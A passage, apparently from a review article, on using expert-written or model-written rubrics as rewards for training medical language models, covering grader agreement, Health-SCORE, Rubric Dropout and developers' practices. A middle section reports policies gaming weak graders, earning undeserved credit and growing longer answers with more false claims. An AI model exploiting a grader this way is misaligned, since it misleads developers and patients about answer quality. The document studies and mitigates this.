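| Recommends about 150 units over four hours | +5 | | met |
| Explains why to correct only partly at first | +4 | | met |
| Shows the steps to 780, then notes the lower, safer dose | +3 | half met | |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | +3 | met | |
| Says the condition is severe and needs caution | +2 | | |
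| Gives the full amount without mentioning the risk | −1 | met | |

A strict grader gives A no points for the half-met criterion, so A earns 7 of 22 points (32%) and B earns 9 (41%). A lenient grader gives A 3 more points, so A scores 45% and beats B, even though A gives the dangerous advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the underlying weakness that meeting easy criteria in a weighted sum can make up for missing a critical one. A physician who noticed this could change the last weight from −1 to −10, and A would score 5% even with the lenient grader.

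### How closely the grader matches physicians

OpenAI tested the grader on 29,511 responses for which physicians had given 60,896 verdicts, and measured its agreement with the physicians using macro-F1. The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that physicians agreed with and the share of physicians' "met" verdicts that the grader matched. Macro-F1 averages this with the F1 score for "not met", so a grader cannot score well by calling everything met.

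According to the summary in *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 matched or exceeded the average physician in five of the benchmark's seven themes and never ranked in the bottom third.

The physicians' verdicts are a modest standard. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that 81.8% of the variation in these verdicts remained after accounting for which physician was grading and which criterion was being applied. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data cannot separate careless slips from stable differences of opinion about particular cases.

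The test also covered only 34 criteria that many conversations share. Most criteria are specific to one conversation, including 85% of those in the part of HealthBench that *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used. Mahmoud and colleagues checked several graders against about 3,200 verdicts by medical experts from another dataset. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, had a macro-F1 of 76.3. The open-weight GPT-OSS-120B reached 80.2, about the same as the leading models of early 2026. Even this four-point gap became important once a policy trained against the two graders.

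### From scores to rewards

A developer can turn such a score into a reward by grading every rollout against its prompt's rubric and passing the results to GRPO. Experts write each rubric once, and the developer can then use it to grade any number of responses to that prompt. Each new prompt needs its own rubric, whereas a reward model can score responses to any prompt.

Gunjal and colleagues avoided this cost by having language models write the criteria from reference answers, with about 7.5 criteria for each of some 20,000 medical questions. They tried two ways of computing the reward. In one, the judge checks every criterion separately and a formula adds up the weights of those the response meets. In the other, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. The second worked slightly better overall, though it is less transparent than a fixed sum.

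One experiment compared physicians' criteria with criteria written by a model. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others.

| What the policy learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| A judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| A judge's overall score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
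| Model-written criteria, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' criteria | 34.8% |
| Model-written criteria, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The difference between the last two rows is probably noise, since another run with model-written criteria of the same kind scored 37.2%. Physicians may therefore save time by approving one good answer per question and letting a model derive the criteria from it. But HealthBench also grades by criteria, which favours policies trained on criteria. In the paper's main comparison, GPT-4o-mini supplied both the rewards and the final grades, so a policy that had learned to exploit this judge would still have scored well.

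*Health-SCORE*, from the health technology group Optum AI, instead reuses the criteria physicians wrote for HealthBench. The team grouped these criteria by meaning, starting with those for tasks on health data, and reduced them to 29 general ones. For example, separate criteria against inventing a laboratory result and against changing a patient's details became one rule against making up clinical information. Two domain experts checked 500 of the assignments over several weeks, whereas the 262 physicians contributed to HealthBench over 11 months.

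For each prompt, a language model rates how relevant each of the 29 criteria is and keeps about 11 on average. The reward is

$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{|C(x)|}\sum_{c\in C(x)} s_c(x,y)$$

where *C*(*x*) is the set of selected criteria. A response gains 1 for each desirable criterion it meets and loses 1 for each undesirable one, so inventing a test result counts no more than poor formatting.

The team graded the trained policies with the physicians' original criteria. On health data tasks, an 8-billion-parameter policy scored 0.345 when trained with the reusable criteria, 0.321 with criteria that GPT-4.1 wrote for each prompt, and 0.278 with a single instruction to follow the user's request. The results were competitive with training on the physicians' own criteria. Selecting criteria for each prompt was essential, since the same policy scored only 0.051 when all 29 criteria applied to every prompt.

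In one example, a user asked for a standard clinical note about a child's ear infection. The original 32-billion-parameter model added findings that nobody had reported, such as a possible bulging eardrum, and scored −0.25. After training, it wrote a short note with only the reported facts and scored 0.82. The training prompts contained the selected criteria, so part of the improvement may come from those criteria being given as instructions. GPT-5, which had no such training, also improved when it received the criteria.

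### How policies exploit the criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, using model-written medical and scientific rubrics. Three stronger models from different companies checked the grader's verdicts. Every 25 steps, the team measured what share of the newly credited criteria, by weight, all three checkers rejected.

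With GPT-4o-mini, the undeserved share of newly earned credit rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.214 to 0.293, then fell to 0.277, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.316.

The graders made the same kinds of mistakes in every run. In 36% of the cases, they gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, as the lenient grader did for response A. In 35%, they credited something the response had only implied, and in 29% they accepted a related idea instead of the one the criterion required.

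The second problem was in the rubrics, and a better grader did not solve it. After the policy was trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the three checkers preferred its medical answers to the starting policy's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting policy's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what went wrong.

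| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. The policy's answers became nearly three times as long. They covered more of the required points but also contained more false claims.

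The results may exaggerate the decline, because the judges were told to pay special attention to false claims and to prefer a short accurate answer to a long one with several errors. No physicians rated the answers. Still, all three judges found the same pattern, and a patient would have good reason to object to a longer answer with more mistakes.

Physicians' criteria may be less vulnerable. In HealthBench, 22.5% of the weight concerns things to avoid. On HealthBench prompts, the trained policy's overall rating, given without a rubric, fell by only 0.24 points. But that policy had trained on the model-written rubrics, so this result does not show how a policy would perform after training for as long on the physicians' rubrics.

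Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They collected the policy's answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely the policy was to write those answers without the rubric. This likelihood stopped rising within 100 steps of when the checkers' scores peaked. Developers can use it to detect when a weak grader has stopped helping, but not to find faults that the rubric leaves out.

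Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make the criteria harder to exploit. At each training step, their method removes a random share of a prompt's criteria and grades all its responses on the rest. Let *a*ₖ be the number of points that criterion *k* adds to a response's lead over its group. If the method drops each criterion with probability *f*, the lead has

$$\text{mean}=(1-f)\sum_k a_k,\qquad \text{variance}=f(1-f)\sum_k a_k^2$$

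Suppose two responses both lead by 4 points, the first because of one criterion and the second because of four worth 1 point each. When half the criteria are dropped at random, both lead by 2 on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first response and 1 for the second. A trick that satisfies one heavily weighted criterion therefore earns a less reliable reward than an answer that is better in several ways. The team offers this as an intuition and has not shown that it explains the results.

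GPT-4o-mini graded the training responses, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, provided the gold scores on other benchmarks. These gold scores are for the 8-billion-parameter policy over 600 steps.

| Benchmark | Criteria dropped | Best score | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | none | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | about half | 31.5 | 30.1 |
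| ResearchQA (science) | none | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| ResearchQA (science) | about half | 69.8 | 57.4 |

In the medical run without dropout, the gold score peaked around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern for learned reward models. Dropping criteria slowed the decline but hardly raised the peak, so a developer who could run regular checks with the stronger judge would do about as well by stopping early. Dropping 60% of the criteria was worse than dropping none.

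Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, the requirement disappears in only one step out of eight. Removing the three as a block makes it disappear half the time, and this improved the gold scores further. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs a rubric's faults before training begins.

### Criteria or learned preferences

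The main advantage of criteria is that an expert can read and correct them. One of the 29 criteria in *Health-SCORE* requires the answer to provide a combination therapy, which is wrong for a patient who needs only one drug. A physician can delete this rule or limit it to suitable cases. If a scalar reward model had learned the same rule from preference pairs, a developer would probably discover it only after a policy had started prescribing unnecessary drugs. Sword Health's team likewise learned about "Okay" only from a policy's behavior.

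Training on criteria also appears to improve results on tests that don't use them. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, training on science rubrics improved results on difficult multiple-choice questions by up to 7% relative to training on a judge's overall score.

Baldo and colleagues argue for learned preferences on the grounds that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include. The best evidence is that the policy Mahmoud and colleagues trained satisfied more criteria but gave worse answers. A physician comparing two answers can mark down padding or a misleading emphasis without having anticipated it. Baldo and colleagues also point to the psychiatrists who agreed poorly even when they rated replies on shared, defined scales.

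That evidence shows a weakness of written criteria, but it does not show that learned preferences would have done better. The reward models trained on the choices of NVIDIA's specialists and Sword Health's psychologists also had faults, and the penalties in Sword Health's remedy amount to negative criteria.

None of these studies compares the two approaches with the same amount of expert work. *Rubrics as Rewards* has no preference reward model among its baselines, and Baldo and colleagues did not train a policy on criteria alone. Ye and Benton came closest, but they used a language model as the expert. They found that rubrics needed far fewer judgments but fine-tuned reward models performed much better. A fair test in medicine would give two groups of physicians the same number of hours, one to write criteria and the other to compare responses. A third group would then judge the resulting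 policies without knowing which method had produced each one.

The two approaches can also be combined. In *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) had five psychiatry experts define criteria for accuracy, clarity and organization, then trained a reward model to apply them using 18,569 question–answer pairs from psychiatry articles. They compared the model's assessments with those of three clinicians on 521 pairs of responses. Where both the clinicians and the model had a preference, they agreed on clarity in all 152 pairs and on organization in 70 of 72, but on clinical accuracy, the criterion that matters most to patients, they agreed in only 147 of 205 (72%).

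Clinicians also compared explanations from the 8-billion-parameter policy trained with this reward and from the original model, without knowing which model had written which. The trained policy made fewer clinical errors on 49% of questions and more on 22%. This is some of the best evidence in medicine that such a reward brings real improvement, though the questions were multiple-choice and the clinicians assessed the reasoning behind the answers.

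### What leading developers use

DeepSeek trained R1 partly with a scalar reward model of helpfulness, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says that the company no longer uses such models for tasks that are hard to verify. It now prepares training data with rubrics and uses a generative reward model to assess the responses. The policy serves as this reward model, and reinforcement learning improves its grading and its writing together.

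DeepSeek reports that the scoring is highly robust and that the method needs only a small, diverse set of human annotations. Its description of the method includes no measured comparison with a scalar model, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the rubrics. Using one network to write and grade answers is also risky, because if it does not detect a false medical claim when writing, it may not detect it when grading either.

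Baldo and colleagues also list the Kimi models, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, among those trained with LLM judges that apply rubrics. The change is not universal, since Amazon still used a scalar reward model for Rufus-Air in 2026.
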